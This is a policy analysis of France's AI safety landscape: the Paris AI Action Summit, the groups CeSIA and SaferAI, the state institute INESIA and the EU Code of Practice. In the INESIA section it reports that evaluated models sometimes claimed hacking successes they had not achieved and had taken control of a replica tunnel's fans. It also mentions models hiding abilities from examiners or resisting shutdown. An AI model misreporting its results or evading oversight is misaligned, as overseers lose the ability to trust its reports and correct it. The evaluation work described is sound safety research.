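The International AI Safety Report got a poor reception at the summit. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, that discussions of the report took place in a back room. *AI Action Summit report*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, described the document as "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit focused more on tools than on rules. It also recorded that a former Chinese ambassador to Britain jokingly suggested "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Ministers rarely read long technical reports, which is normally a reason to have the scientists present the findings to them.

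The summit also neglected the company frameworks. Beforehand, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* had called Paris a unique opportunity for countries to agree on their next steps against large-scale risks, using lessons from nuclear power and aviation. But the programme contained no follow-up on the Seoul promises, as Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI complained in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025). According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, companies and researchers presented frameworks and new security threats at meetings they had hastily arranged in hotels around the city.

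The organisers did not publicise even good news on the subject. *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, published by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that they added companies including Nvidia and the American start-up Magic to a pledge's list of signatories two days before the opening, without announcing it. This was probably the Seoul pledge, because SaferAI later scored both companies on their frameworks. A public session would have embarrassed the hosts, since Mistral had no framework to present. This is a plausible motive for leaving the subject out, but there is no direct evidence for it, and a general wish to talk about opportunities would explain the omission just as well.

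Banners in the main hall of the Grand Palais read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to Campos and Touzet. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that speakers told delegates from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. The slogan was badly chosen for a week when a hundred scientists had a report on these risks to discuss, although a sceptic could reply that a consensus report on risks does not show that extinction is likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh also noticed that discussions of current harms were muted. This is harder to reconcile with the organisers' case, because present harms were supposed to be the reason for the change.

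People's impressions of the summit depended on where they spent their time. John McDermid, who directs a centre for safe autonomous systems at the University of York, attended events across five days and concluded that safety was a global problem with many sides. He described the benefits and risks of the most advanced AI as the week's common theme (McDermid, *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*, 2025). A British official was more critical, telling the consultancy DGA Group that the French had invited 1,000 people, "950 of whom were irrelevant" to the challenges (*Paris AI Action Summit*, 2025). The criticism is fair if the purpose was an agreement on dangerous models, which needs only a few governments and companies, but the other 950 would be the right people to invite for an agreement about work or access to technology.

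### Investment: what was promised

Around the time of the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion investment plan for Europe.

| Announcement | Amount | Who was to pay |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure in France | €109 billion | Private investors |
| EU investment plan | €200 billion | €50 billion from public funds, including €20 billion for very large computing centres |
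| EU AI Champions initiative | €150 billion | Companies and private investors |
| Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI | €400 million to begin with | Governments and companies |

Without the €50 billion of public money, the Commission's plan comes to €150 billion, the same as the companies' initiative, so the two announcements almost certainly describe the same money and their totals should not be added together. Current AI started with about a sixth of the €2.5 billion over five years that the chairman of the foreign affairs committee had mentioned to Bouverot a week earlier.

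These were all pledges. Neither Macron nor von der Leyen could order private investors to spend, and data centres take years to build. The €109 billion was also more than 40 times the €2.5 billion that two national plans had put into AI since 2018, according to Chappaz. The state had been slow to spend even its own, much smaller AI budget. Macron also announced a third phase of the national AI strategy at the summit, but the Cour des comptes notes that the government settled its outlines only in the following months.

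Even so, the announcements mattered politically. A few weeks earlier, President Trump had presented Stargate, a private American project worth $500 billion over four years, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap model that performed about as well as the American ones. French officials feared that investors would see AI as a contest between two countries. The €109 billion in announced investment let Macron argue that France was competing too. Some visitors found this distasteful, and Schoemaker, in *Where Are All The People?*, reported the common view that the summit had been partly a trade fair for Paris's AI ambitions.

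### Macron and Vance

Macron summed up his offer to investors as "plug, baby, plug", a play on Trump's "drill, baby, drill". France has plenty of nuclear electricity, so a company can connect a data centre without burning more gas. He also supported regulation, saying "We need these rules for AI to move forward", according to the BBC report quoted in eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*. The reasoning is that customers will not use a technology they distrust, so moderate rules help the industry grow. Officials called this approach a third way between America and China.

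JD Vance, the American vice-president, said on the second day that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and he attacked countries that wanted to burden AI companies with regulation. He said the United States meant to develop AI faster and would be the best partner for countries that wanted to join in. He also suggested that when a very large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

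Vance's question is fair, and French officials had made much the same argument about small firms on Mistral's behalf. But the argument fits the European case badly. Big technology companies had spent 2023 trying to weaken the AI Act's duties for their models, which they would hardly have done if those duties protected them from competition. A rule, such as a test for biological weapons, could also be worth having even if it suited an established company.

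The two men were much closer on severe risks than they sounded. They disagreed about whether Europe should have its own rules and whose technology it should buy, but neither used the occasion to press companies on their Seoul promises. Chappaz told deputies that the EU had also repeated its wish at the summit to simplify the rules and make innovation easier, so the European side was already moving slowly in the American direction.

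### What the signatories agreed on safety

The summit's final document, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, lists six priorities, including wider access to AI, good conditions for innovation, and AI that is sustainable for people and the planet. "Safe" and "secure" come fifth and sixth in a list of seven qualities that AI should have, after "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "ethical".

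One short paragraph of the declaration deals directly with safety. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on trust and safety. They praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing international cooperation and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They also promise to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to the integrity of information.

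In diplomatic language, to "note" something is to mention it without supporting it. The signatories did not ask the companies to keep their promises or set a date for checking whether they had. They also left out the International AI Safety Report, biological weapons and loss of control. They reaffirmed their support for an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but governments had already agreed on both at the United Nations in September 2024. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, found the text weak even on information integrity. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, RSF welcomed the mention of the subject but was disappointed that nobody had committed to concrete measures.

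American pressure may explain part of this. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The final text mentions the United Nations several times and includes a passage on energy, so the French refused two of the three conditions. Leaving out existential risk was not a concession, since they had been calling it science fiction themselves. A draft that leaked by the first morning already contained only a passing reference to Bletchley's aims.

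### Two refusals and four totals

The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, for different reasons. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports a widespread belief that the Americans objected partly to its language on diversity and inclusion, which clashed with the Trump administration's politics. The British government said publicly that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security.

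Others doubted the British explanation. Laetitia Saint-Paul, who chaired the March hearing, thought Britain wanted to leave its own AI industry room to grow. A British minister denied that his government was siding with Washington. Chappaz told deputies that Britain had been closely involved in preparing the summit and that France still hoped to win it over. The stated reason is at least consistent with Britain's role at Bletchley, but eWeek pointed out that Britain's new AI plan hardly mentioned safety, so it is difficult to see the refusal as a stand on principle.

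Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which had all signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the Paris list. Ó hÉigeartaigh says several governments from the Bletchley process refused, though a missing name can also mean that a government sent nobody with the authority to sign. China did sign. In *The Paris Summit*, Torchio (2025) asked whether the absence of two leading AI nations meant the end of global AI safety.

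News reports and analyses give different totals for the signatories, mainly because they count different things. The Canadian copy of the list has 58 states. The European Union and the African Union Commission also signed, which makes 60, the figure Torchio uses. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs. Santucci's *Paris AI Action Summit* gives 61 countries, a figure that almost certainly includes the two unions. Reporters Without Borders counted 62 signatories. Late signatures probably account for the one or two above 60.

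### The French groups before and during the summit

CeSIA lists three contributions to the summit: a symposium, a side event and a written submission to the consultation. The symposium is the best known, and featured keynotes by Bengio and by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Segerie's CV lists it under the February summit, but it took place four months earlier, on the afternoon of 14 October 2024, according to *Paris AI Safety Symposium*, the event page of SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre. The CV's description of the symposium as "co-organised" is defensible but generous. Vincent Corruble, CeSIA's scientific director, organised it in his role as a researcher at Sorbonne Université, and the event page names CeSIA as one of three supporters.

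In October the consultation was still open and the panel included people working on the future French safety institute, so an argument made then could influence the programme.

On 11 February, the summit's second day, CeSIA and Sorbonne University held an official side event on the role of AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models. According to the invitation, CeSIA's *Registation* [sic], the discussion was meant to cover the first results of the international network of these institutes and how the institutes could help scientists and governments agree on the main risks. SCAI's *Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks* listed the British institute as a participant, with INESIA and the EU's AI Office to be confirmed.

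Segerie describes the event as hosted with GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance; METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own; and the United Nations. Neither announcement mentions any of the three, and both list Sorbonne University as the only partner. The others may have joined later or sent speakers.

CeSIA's event at the Sorbonne came too late to change the summit statement. World leaders met across the river at the Grand Palais that same day, and the draft had been circulating since the previous morning. Officials in the audience could still take ideas back to their offices.

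The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) also held a conference in Paris that month, with sessions that mixed the two fields CeSIA feared were drifting apart. Crawford spoke about energy and, according to Knott's notes, suggested that European regulators could count climate damage among the risks that AI companies have to assess. Another session covered how to choose the values that AI systems should follow, perhaps through citizens' assemblies. French groups benefited from having the conference nearby. Segerie does not claim to have helped organise it, but he lists a workshop with IASEAI at UNESCO a year later. He also contributed to an India–France round table on AI policy at Sciences Po, a useful connection because India co-chaired the Paris summit and was to host the next one.

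CeSIA's submission to the consultation received 11 citations. The consultation's final report listed five priorities, and comparing them with the summit's results gives some idea of how far each one got.

| What participants asked for | What the summit produced |
|---|---|
| International scientific cooperation on AI risks, and a real say for civil society and poorer countries | Renewed support for the scientific panel and dialogue already agreed at the UN |
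| A public report card on companies' commitments, and clear thresholds for oversight | A sentence that notes the voluntary commitments |
| A worldwide programme of AI education, and a task force on jobs | A planned network of observatories on AI and work |
| A ranking of models by energy use, and compulsory efficiency standards | A comparison of more than 200 models' energy efficiency, a coalition and an observatory, but no compulsory standards |
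| AI for health care, climate action and the fight against disinformation | Current AI, with €400 million to begin with |

The participants got most of what they wanted when they asked for a fund or a research body, but little when their proposals would have imposed duties on companies. The clearest example is the report card, which experts and citizens requested through the organisers' own consultation. The statement includes nothing like it, although it would have closely resembled SaferAI's ratings and cost very little, and February 2025 was the obvious time to introduce it because of the deadline for the companies' frameworks.

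Even the successes are hard to trace to the consultation. In November 2024, around the time the consultation closed, the government launched the competition that produced the energy comparison. There is no sign that the arguments for which the report cited CeSIA reached the statement or a leader's speech. The French groups had access to meetings around the summit, but its text and programme were decided elsewhere.

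### Afterwards: three tracks at CeSIA

Campos and Touzet called the summit "a successful fundraiser" and "a setback for global AI risk management", and warned of an "AI safety winter", in which governments and funders would lose interest. But they found the first drafts of the EU's Code of Practice promising, and welcomed von der Leyen's proposal for a European AI research council modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. They took the most charitable view of Britain's refusal to sign, suggesting that it might want to defend the legacy of Bletchley and could form a "risk management bloc" with the EU.

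For later summits, they supported an Oxford report's idea of having two tracks, one for the most advanced models and a larger one for AI for the public good. If that failed, they suggested a new forum inspired by the 1955 Geneva conference on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Scientists from rival countries discussed civilian benefits there, and the contacts they made helped governments to discuss the dangers later.

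The Geneva example suggests that a meeting about benefits can prepare the way for cooperation on risks, and the organisers of the Paris summit might have defended their event on the same grounds. But governments owned most nuclear reactors and all nuclear bombs, so scientists who reported to governments could discuss what mattered. Private companies build the leading AI models, and the Paris programme had no session in which those companies had to account for them.

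Ó hÉigeartaigh argued instead that trying to bring Bletchley's aims back into the next summit "would be a mistake", because it would mix subjects that experts handle better separately and set their supporters against each other. He preferred narrow talks on security, led by the countries with the strongest technical teams. Such talks might also suit the Americans, since they would affect only the most advanced models. His plan is more realistic than the two-track summit, but it relies mainly on Britain and the United States. French groups would have much less influence over these talks than over a summit in Paris.

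SaferAI did not change course much, despite its leaders' anger. It was already working on European standards and advising companies, and the article suggested it would continue to do so. The clearest change came in July 2025, when it switched to rating only the safety frameworks, in effect carrying out the missing follow-up itself. It is unclear whether the Paris summit prompted that decision, because most of the frameworks did not exist when SaferAI produced its first ratings in 2024, so it could hardly have rated them earlier.

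CeSIA's response to the summit can be seen mainly in how it later organised its work. By early 2026, according to Segerie's CV, the team had three tracks. The French track covers national policy and influence on the G7, the European track covers the implementation of the AI Act, and the international track covers the red-lines campaign. CeSIA's publications also shifted towards international cooperation. In 2025 its researchers co-wrote a plan for several countries to develop advanced AI together, and a paper on the areas of technical safety in which rival powers could cooperate.

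The dates only partly support the idea that the three tracks were a reaction to Paris. The summit may have shown the group how little it could achieve by persuading its own government, and led it to look for other places to apply pressure. But Segerie contributed to all three rounds of drafting of the EU Code, which began in 2024, and the opinion article with Bengio's support that preceded the red-lines campaign also came before the summit. The interest in the G7 has a simple explanation, since France was due to chair it in 2026. Segerie gives no reason for the new structure in his CV.

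The centre's events differed more clearly between the Paris summit and the next one, held in New Delhi a year later. In Paris, it invited officials to discuss what safety institutes could contribute. In New Delhi, it brought together officials from the EU, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark and Canada to define which AI risks are unacceptable.

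## INESIA: the French state's own AI safety institute

On 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit opened, AI minister Clara Chappaz launched the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA). It is France's version of an AI safety institute, but it is not a separate legal entity. Four existing public bodies carry out its work, and two government departments steer them.

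### A plan from Institut Montaigne

A year earlier, Milo Rignell had argued in Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024) that France needed a public authority for AI. Britain, the United States and Singapore had announced AI safety institutes in late 2023, and the think tank had been recommending something similar since April 2023. Rignell proposed that the government set up an evaluation centre in 2024 by bringing together the bodies already working on the subject. Parliament would then pass a law creating the authority, which would assess the most advanced AI and help companies manage its risks and comply with the AI Act.

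The proposal suited the politics of the moment because officials could support the centre without taking a side on the AI Act. The French government had just spent the autumn opposing binding rules for general-purpose models, and Rignell presented evaluation as useful with or without such rules. A government that tests models can step in when it finds an unacceptable risk, even if the law is weak, and the test results can help officials update a strict law as the technology changes.

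Rignell also unintentionally showed why the state needed people who could interpret test scores. He wrote that GPT-4's IQ was higher than that of 80% to 99% of the population. The figures match GPT-4's percentiles on the GRE, an exam for applicants to postgraduate courses, but those percentiles compare the model only with people who sat the exam.

INESIA closely resembles the centre that Rignell wanted as a first step, but Institut Montaigne was not alone in asking for one, and no single group can take much of the credit. The prime minister's committee on generative AI called for a national evaluation capacity two months after Institut Montaigne's proposal, CeSIA says it advised the government on the plan, and Britain already had a working institute. France had also been a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, before it had an institute of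 its own.

### Why a network

The government took only the first of Rignell's steps. INESIA would unite the main national specialists "without creating a new legal structure", according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs*. The timing made this attractive because a network could start before the summit. A new agency needs a legal text, a budget and a director, and in January 2025 France had no budget for the year because the National Assembly had brought down the previous government in December.

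The members had also worked together before. ANSSI had led an analysis of AI's cyber risks with experts from Inria, the LNE, PEReN, the data protection authority CNIL and AMIAD, the armed forces ministry's AI agency. Nineteen countries co-signed the analysis, which ANSSI then used as the basis for an exercise on cyberattacks against AI systems (ANSSI, 2025). The CNIL, the only independent regulator among these bodies, did not join INESIA, whose four members all answer to the government.

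INESIA was set up quickly, without legislation, so it lacks legal powers. An authority created by law could require a developer to hand over documents or an unreleased model, but INESIA can only ask for them. Ministers, companies and campaigners also have no statute to consult on what it must examine and publish. By contrast, a decree defines the remit of Viginum, a service that detects foreign manipulation of online debate. Viginum belongs to the SGDSN, the defence and security secretariat that co-steers INESIA, and is overseen by an ethics and scientific committee and the CNIL.

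### Four members

| Member | What it is | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | National cybersecurity agency | Specialists in attacking and defending computer systems |
| Inria | National research institute for computer science | Researchers, and a programme on AI evaluation |
| LNE | State measurement and testing laboratory | More than 15 years of AI testing and over 1,500 evaluations |
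| PEReN | State centre of expertise on digital regulation | Technical help in applying the rules |

The LNE, which CeSIA had once expected to host the institute, has the longest record of testing AI products. Its evaluations cover language processing, images and robotics. LNE (2025) lists three missions for INESIA: evaluating the reliability and performance of models, making advanced models secure, and supporting regulation. Much of this is ordinary product testing. Factory managers who buy a robot want to know how often it makes mistakes, whether or not they worry about catastrophic risks.

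At the time of the summit, ANSSI warned that unexpected behaviour in an AI makes a suspected attack particularly hard to investigate and repair. It advised organisations to design their systems to cope without the AI component for a long time, and called for more research on evaluating AI. The warning is close to a problem AI safety researchers have worked on for years, which is that nobody can fully explain why a large model does what it does. ANSSI took this seriously without relying on a theory of runaway AI, because it has to tell a hospital or a ministry when a system is safe to switch back on.

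### What joint steering implies

The SGDSN and the DGE, the economy ministry's industrial policy directorate, steer INESIA together, but they want different things from it. In the *Rapport d’activité 2024*, SGDSN head Nicolas Roche describes the core of its mission as defending the nation's fundamental interests. The DGE promotes French companies. The industrial view was more prominent at the launch. Indiplomacy reported Chappaz as saying the institute would "build trust" and let people use AI with confidence. The LNE called public trust fundamental to widespread adoption of AI.

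The arrangement has advantages for a small institute. The SGDSN prepares the president's defence councils, so a worrying test result can reach Macron quickly. The DGE knows the companies and strongly influences what France says in Brussels about the AI Act. An independent agency without these contacts might have less effect, even if its tests were better.

If INESIA found that a new Mistral model gave substantial help to someone planning a chemical attack, the two departments that supervise it would gain little from telling Mistral's customers. One department is responsible for helping Mistral grow, and the other has good reasons to keep the details secret. A private warning to the company might fix the problem, and publishing the details could help an attacker, but customers would not learn how serious the flaw had been. There is no evidence that either department has suppressed a result,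 but the structure gives outsiders little assurance that this could not happen.

The two supervisors are also less opposed than their names suggest. Roche writes in the same report that French industry must take its full place in an international competition. A security official who thinks dependence on American models is itself a danger may be as reluctant as the DGE to embarrass a French developer.

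### Money and the first roadmap

INESIA's researchers and engineers come from its four members, so their salaries are spread across those members' budgets. The clearest figure for new money is the €13.5 million that Inria is putting into a research programme on the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) announced the programme in October, after Inria presented it in September. The money falls under France 2030, which also supports INESIA.

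In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its own AI institute, roughly eight times the €13.5 million for the Inria programme. The programme is still large by the standards of the French safety groups. Even if Inria spread the money over five years, the annual amount would be more than eight times CeSIA's 2024 budget.

Cybersecurity gets far more money. A €200 million state plan sets aside about €130 million for AI in digital defence, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : 130 M€ fléchés vers l’IA défensive* (2026). The rest will fund other work, including telecoms security and quantum-resistant encryption. The SGDSN's funding, which covers ANSSI, rose by €23 million to €318 million in 2026, according to the Sénat. That increase alone is larger than the whole Inria programme. These sums pay for different things, and some of the defensive work may also improve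 evaluation, but they show that a French official with a good proposal is most likely to find money in cybersecurity.

INESIA's first roadmap came from the same department. On 25 March 2026 Roche told deputies that the SGDSN had coordinated it, along with strategies on space, cybersecurity and national resilience. The hearing was about foreign manipulation of information (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*, 2026). For its strategy on that subject, the SGDSN had involved members of parliament and run a public consultation that drew more than 10,000 contributions. The safety groups could reasonably ask for the same involvement and consultation before INESIA's next roadmap.

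### The work presented in December 2026

On 7 December 2026, almost two years after its launch, INESIA held a public day on AI evaluation and safety. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* describes the work INESIA presented on cyberattacks, AI agents, biological and chemical knowledge, and the manipulation of information.

The cybersecurity results are the most concrete. Advanced models can analyse source code, reason about mathematics and carry out complex technical tasks, and ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on what this means for national security. The report covers flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet), a forged signature and a replica of a road tunnel. AI models took control of the replica's fans, according to *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* (Boero, 2026). Tunnel fans clear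 smoke during a fire, so an intruder who controls them can endanger lives.

The models stumbled about as often as they impressed, in Boero's summary, and some claimed successes they had not achieved. An attacker who trusted such a model would waste time on break-ins that had never happened. Evaluators therefore cannot rely on a model's account of its own performance and have to check the target. A replica tunnel is good for this because they can see whether the model controls the fans. The false claims also matter for loss of control, since people who supervise AI agents rely partly on what the agents report. But a model can report a false success by mistake, without aiming to mislead its user.

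ANSSI presents the same skills as an opportunity for defenders, who could use models to find weaknesses quickly. That is reasonable and fits the state's new spending on defensive AI. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more depends on who finds a flaw first and how long the system's owners take to fix it. For example, a tunnel operator may need months to update equipment that an attacker's model can probe in an afternoon.

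Tests of this kind go out of date as fast as the benchmarks in SaferAI's risk models. Days before the INESIA event, two OpenAI models passed Britain's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Euronews' *Deux modèles d’OpenAI réussissent en 5 h le test de piratage* (2026). INESIA's first aim for 2027 is stronger evaluation methods, but it will probably need them sooner.

The work on AI agents is harder to judge because ANSSI's description of it repeats the sentence on cyberattacks word for word, almost certainly through an editing slip. ANSSI does say that it uses INESIA's results in its security advice on deploying agents. The safety groups worry both that attackers could use agents and that agents could ignore their instructions while working for their legitimate owners, but ANSSI's description mentions only the first risk.

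To assess weapons risks, INESIA measured how much sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry models reveal. ANSSI puts this work under a heading that also covers nuclear, radiological and explosive risks, but mentions no measurements for those. The knowledge a model reveals is a limited indicator of risk, since someone might find the same facts in a library and still fail in the laboratory. The work is still progress, because France can now make its own measurements. In 2024, the prime minister's committee relied on an American study when it judged that AI did not make biological attacks easier.

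The last area comes more from the SGDSN than from any safety group. INESIA measures the positions models' answers take on narratives circulating in public debate. In March, Roche had told deputies that faked images and videos were not so hard to detect, and that the deeper problem was that foreign powers might manipulate the AI models themselves. A chatbot that has absorbed planted material could repeat it to millions of people who believe they are getting a neutral answer.

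This threat is plausible but hard to measure. Viginum avoids judging opinions by looking for foreign actors and artificial amplification, and Roche insisted that it is not a "ministry of truth". But if a chatbot repeats a claim that Moscow likes, its answer doesn't show whether the claim came from a Russian network of fake websites or from the many French people who sincerely hold that view. INESIA will need a careful way to distinguish the two, or a government department will end up judging chatbots on their politics.

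### The international network

INESIA also gives France a team to send to the international network. Campus France lists Canada, South Korea, the United States, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, Britain and the European Commission as partners in the network. The main benefit for a country with a modest evaluation budget is that it can compare methods with other members and avoid building every test from scratch. INESIA wants closer technical cooperation with the other institutes in 2027.

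Prestige is also a motive. France is far behind the United States and China in creating AI models, and Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes the promotion of the institute as an attempt to gain influence in AI safety instead. A month earlier, Macron had invited researchers and industry figures to the Élysée to discuss AI safety, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). Testing a model costs much less than training one, and a country can become good at it without a company the size of OpenAI. Seeking prestige this way is a problem only if other governments have reason to think that France judges foreign models more harshly than its own.

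### Room for independent groups

There is no sign that INESIA has given CeSIA or SaferAI a contract, published research with them or hired their staff. The best evidence of a state institute supporting either group is a grant from Britain's AI Security Institute for CeSIA's 2026 tests of chatbot filters.

That could change, as INESIA's aims for 2027 include closer ties with what ANSSI calls the "national ecosystem" of AI evaluation. The phrase may well refer mainly to companies and university laboratories. INESIA also wants to develop French skills in adversarial methods, or trying to make a model misbehave, which Giskard and PRISM Eval already do commercially. These companies are easier partners for the DGE than a group that campaigns for binding limits, and a contract with them would also count as industrial policy.

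CeSIA and SaferAI do have something to offer INESIA. CeSIA has built tests, found a flaw in one of them and published the correction, which is useful experience for an institute that wants to improve its methods. SaferAI's work on cyber risk uses an AI model's test scores to estimate the harm attackers could do with it, which could help INESIA explain to ministers why its own test results matter. INESIA also plans to follow up on how people diagnose AI incidents, which might produce the data on real attacks that SaferAI badly needs for its risk models.

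Contracts would raise doubts about the groups' judgments. SaferAI helped a company write its safety framework and then graded it, which left the grade open to doubt. A group that depended on a network co-steered by the DGE would face the same doubt whenever it commented on Mistral. INESIA is also very unlikely to publish a ranking of AI companies with the French champion at the bottom, or to tell the government that its position in Brussels is wrong. Independent groups are most useful when they can do both.

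### The groups' agenda or the state's?

In two respects, INESIA looks like a victory for the safety groups. The state now tests whether advanced models can help people attack computer systems or share dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, and such misuse is half of what the groups mean by AI safety. INESIA also departs from the government's doctrine that the law should govern the uses of AI and not the technology itself, because measuring what information a model can provide about pathogens, before anyone has put it to a particular use, treats the model as a source of risk.

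ANSSI's own work moved in the same direction, from people attacking AI systems in the 2025 exercise to AI systems attacking other targets in the 2026 report. Safety researchers had been asking about the latter for years.

National security still explains the choice of subjects better than the groups' influence does. At the launch, the economy ministry spoke of studying all the effects of AI and of its use in medicine, education and industry. By December 2026, ANSSI described all the work presented as having the single purpose of adapting the state's response to AI's national security risks. That work included foreign manipulation of information, a priority of the SGDSN, but not loss of control, unless the work on agents includes it. However, Inria's reliability programme may preserve some of the original breadth, and ANSSI, as a cybersecurity agency, has reason to stress security when it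 describes shared work.

The narrower focus isn't unique to France. Rignell observed in January 2024 that the British and American governments were evaluating the most advanced models mainly for national security risks. The groups should also not dismiss the stability this focus brings. France has changed its AI minister since the launch, but the SGDSN is a permanent department that stays in place when ministers leave, and a president who has held a defence council on AI will find it hard to cut the budget of the people who test it.

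CeSIA and SaferAI are most concerned about the gap in studying what a model might do on its own. A test of whether a model can break into a tunnel's control system is little evidence of whether it would hide an ability from its examiners or resist an order to stop. INESIA has the computer scientists to study this, and ANSSI describes its remit as including the behaviour of advanced AI and the limiting of large-scale risks. INESIA would not need a new law to begin, only a decision by the SGDSN and the DGE to spend some of their evaluators' time on loss of control.

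## Working through Brussels: the EU Code of Practice and its enforcement

The European Commission's AI Office can require a company to hand over a document or an unreleased model, whereas INESIA can only ask. French safety groups also had a better chance of influencing the AI Office's requirements than of changing a decision at the Élysée. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 participants helped to prepare the Code. Even a group of seven people, with no voters or factories to offer a French minister, can send a drafter in Brussels a workable paragraph on how to test a model.

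The AI Office needed that kind of help. In 2026, shortly before it gained its full powers, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). LawAI (2026) noted that the office's yearly budget was smaller than the €190 million package Meta had reportedly offered a single researcher.

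### Four versions in ten months

Independent experts chaired the four working groups that drafted the Code. One dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern every provider. The other three dealt with systemic risk, including risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025).

| Version | Published | Deadline for written comments |
|---|---|---|
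| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | – |

Respondents had only two weeks to answer a long technical document, and the second round ran over Christmas. This favoured organisations that had already worked out their positions, including CeSIA and SaferAI, which had spent years working almost entirely on these issues.

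Companies had more access than anyone else. The chairs held separate workshops for model providers, the first three weeks before there was a draft. Siméon Campos of SaferAI counted more than ten of these workshops in a talk that August, *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025). He thought the heavy involvement of experts was a strength of the process, since few people know about the most advanced AI and even fewer about managing its risks.

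The third draft had two commitments for all providers and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *Commission experts publish third draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final version cut the 16 to ten and put them in a separate chapter on safety and security.

### What the safety chapter requires

The chapter takes the voluntary safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul and turns them into a procedure that a regulator can check. By Campos's account, a company that signs has to do the following:

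1. **Write a framework** for managing severe risks, follow it throughout the model's life and update it when a new risk appears.
2. **Identify the risks.** Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for new features of a model that could create other dangers.
3. **Analyse each risk.** This means testing the model, describing how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how serious it is.
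4. **Compare the result with its own limits.** If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and repeats the analysis before it goes ahead.
5. **Protect the model from theft** by criminals, hostile companies and its own employees, though not necessarily by states.
6. **Send the AI Office a report** when it releases a model. The report explains how the company wants the model to behave and why it considers the risks acceptable, and includes a small random sample of the test records.
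7. **Make individuals responsible.** Each risk needs an executive who answers for it, and other people have to oversee and audit the work.
8. **Report serious incidents.** If someone uses a model to break into critical infrastructure, the company has two days.

The estimates in the third step can be rough. Campos gave the example of a 1% to 10% chance, with given safeguards, that someone misuses a model to kill more than 1,000 people. He believed some laboratories already made such estimates but kept them private because they would look terrible in public. Under the Code, the AI Office will see these estimates, though the public may not.

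The chapter also requires less work than its length suggests. A company that has shown its most capable model to be safe has little extra to do for smaller models with similar safeguards. Campos said some chairs wanted to raise the law's computing threshold tenfold, which would leave the AI Office with far fewer models to supervise. It would also address the complaint that a fixed threshold covers more developers every year.

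The fourth step is the weakest, because each company still decides how much risk is acceptable. *Attachez vos ceintures*, CeSIA's newsletter of July 2026, compares this with the European safety standard for large aircraft. That standard is 1,389 pages long and requires the chance of any failure that could destroy the plane to be less than one in a billion per hour of flight. Public inspectors check the manufacturer's evidence and take part in the test flights, whereas AI developers, according to CeSIA, assess their own work.

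The comparison fairly describes who sets the limit. CeSIA went further and wrote, without offering evidence, that AI incidents now happen daily because there is no independent evaluation. It also wrote that the AI Act "imposes nothing on users", which is true of the chapter on general-purpose models but not of the whole Act. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) points out, for instance, that businesses deploying certain AI systems have had new transparency duties since August 2026.

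### French ideas in the final text

Segerie makes the strongest claim of French influence on the Code in his CV, where he writes that CeSIA contributed to all three rounds and that the final draft included its recommendations "verbatim". He doesn't quote a sentence, name a measure or say which draft first included the wording, so readers can't check the claim against the Code. It is plausible, since drafters who have to process hundreds of comments in a few weeks will welcome well-written text. But even if the Code does include CeSIA's wording, that wording could just as easily clarify a definition as create a duty. For now, CeSIA's influence remains a claim, and Segerie describes only its participation in the rounds clearly enough to assess.

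Campos was more modest about SaferAI, saying that it had published its own framework for managing AI risk and that the Code had since "largely improved upon" that framework. It is possible to trace whether three of the ideas SaferAI has promoted were included in the final text or left out.

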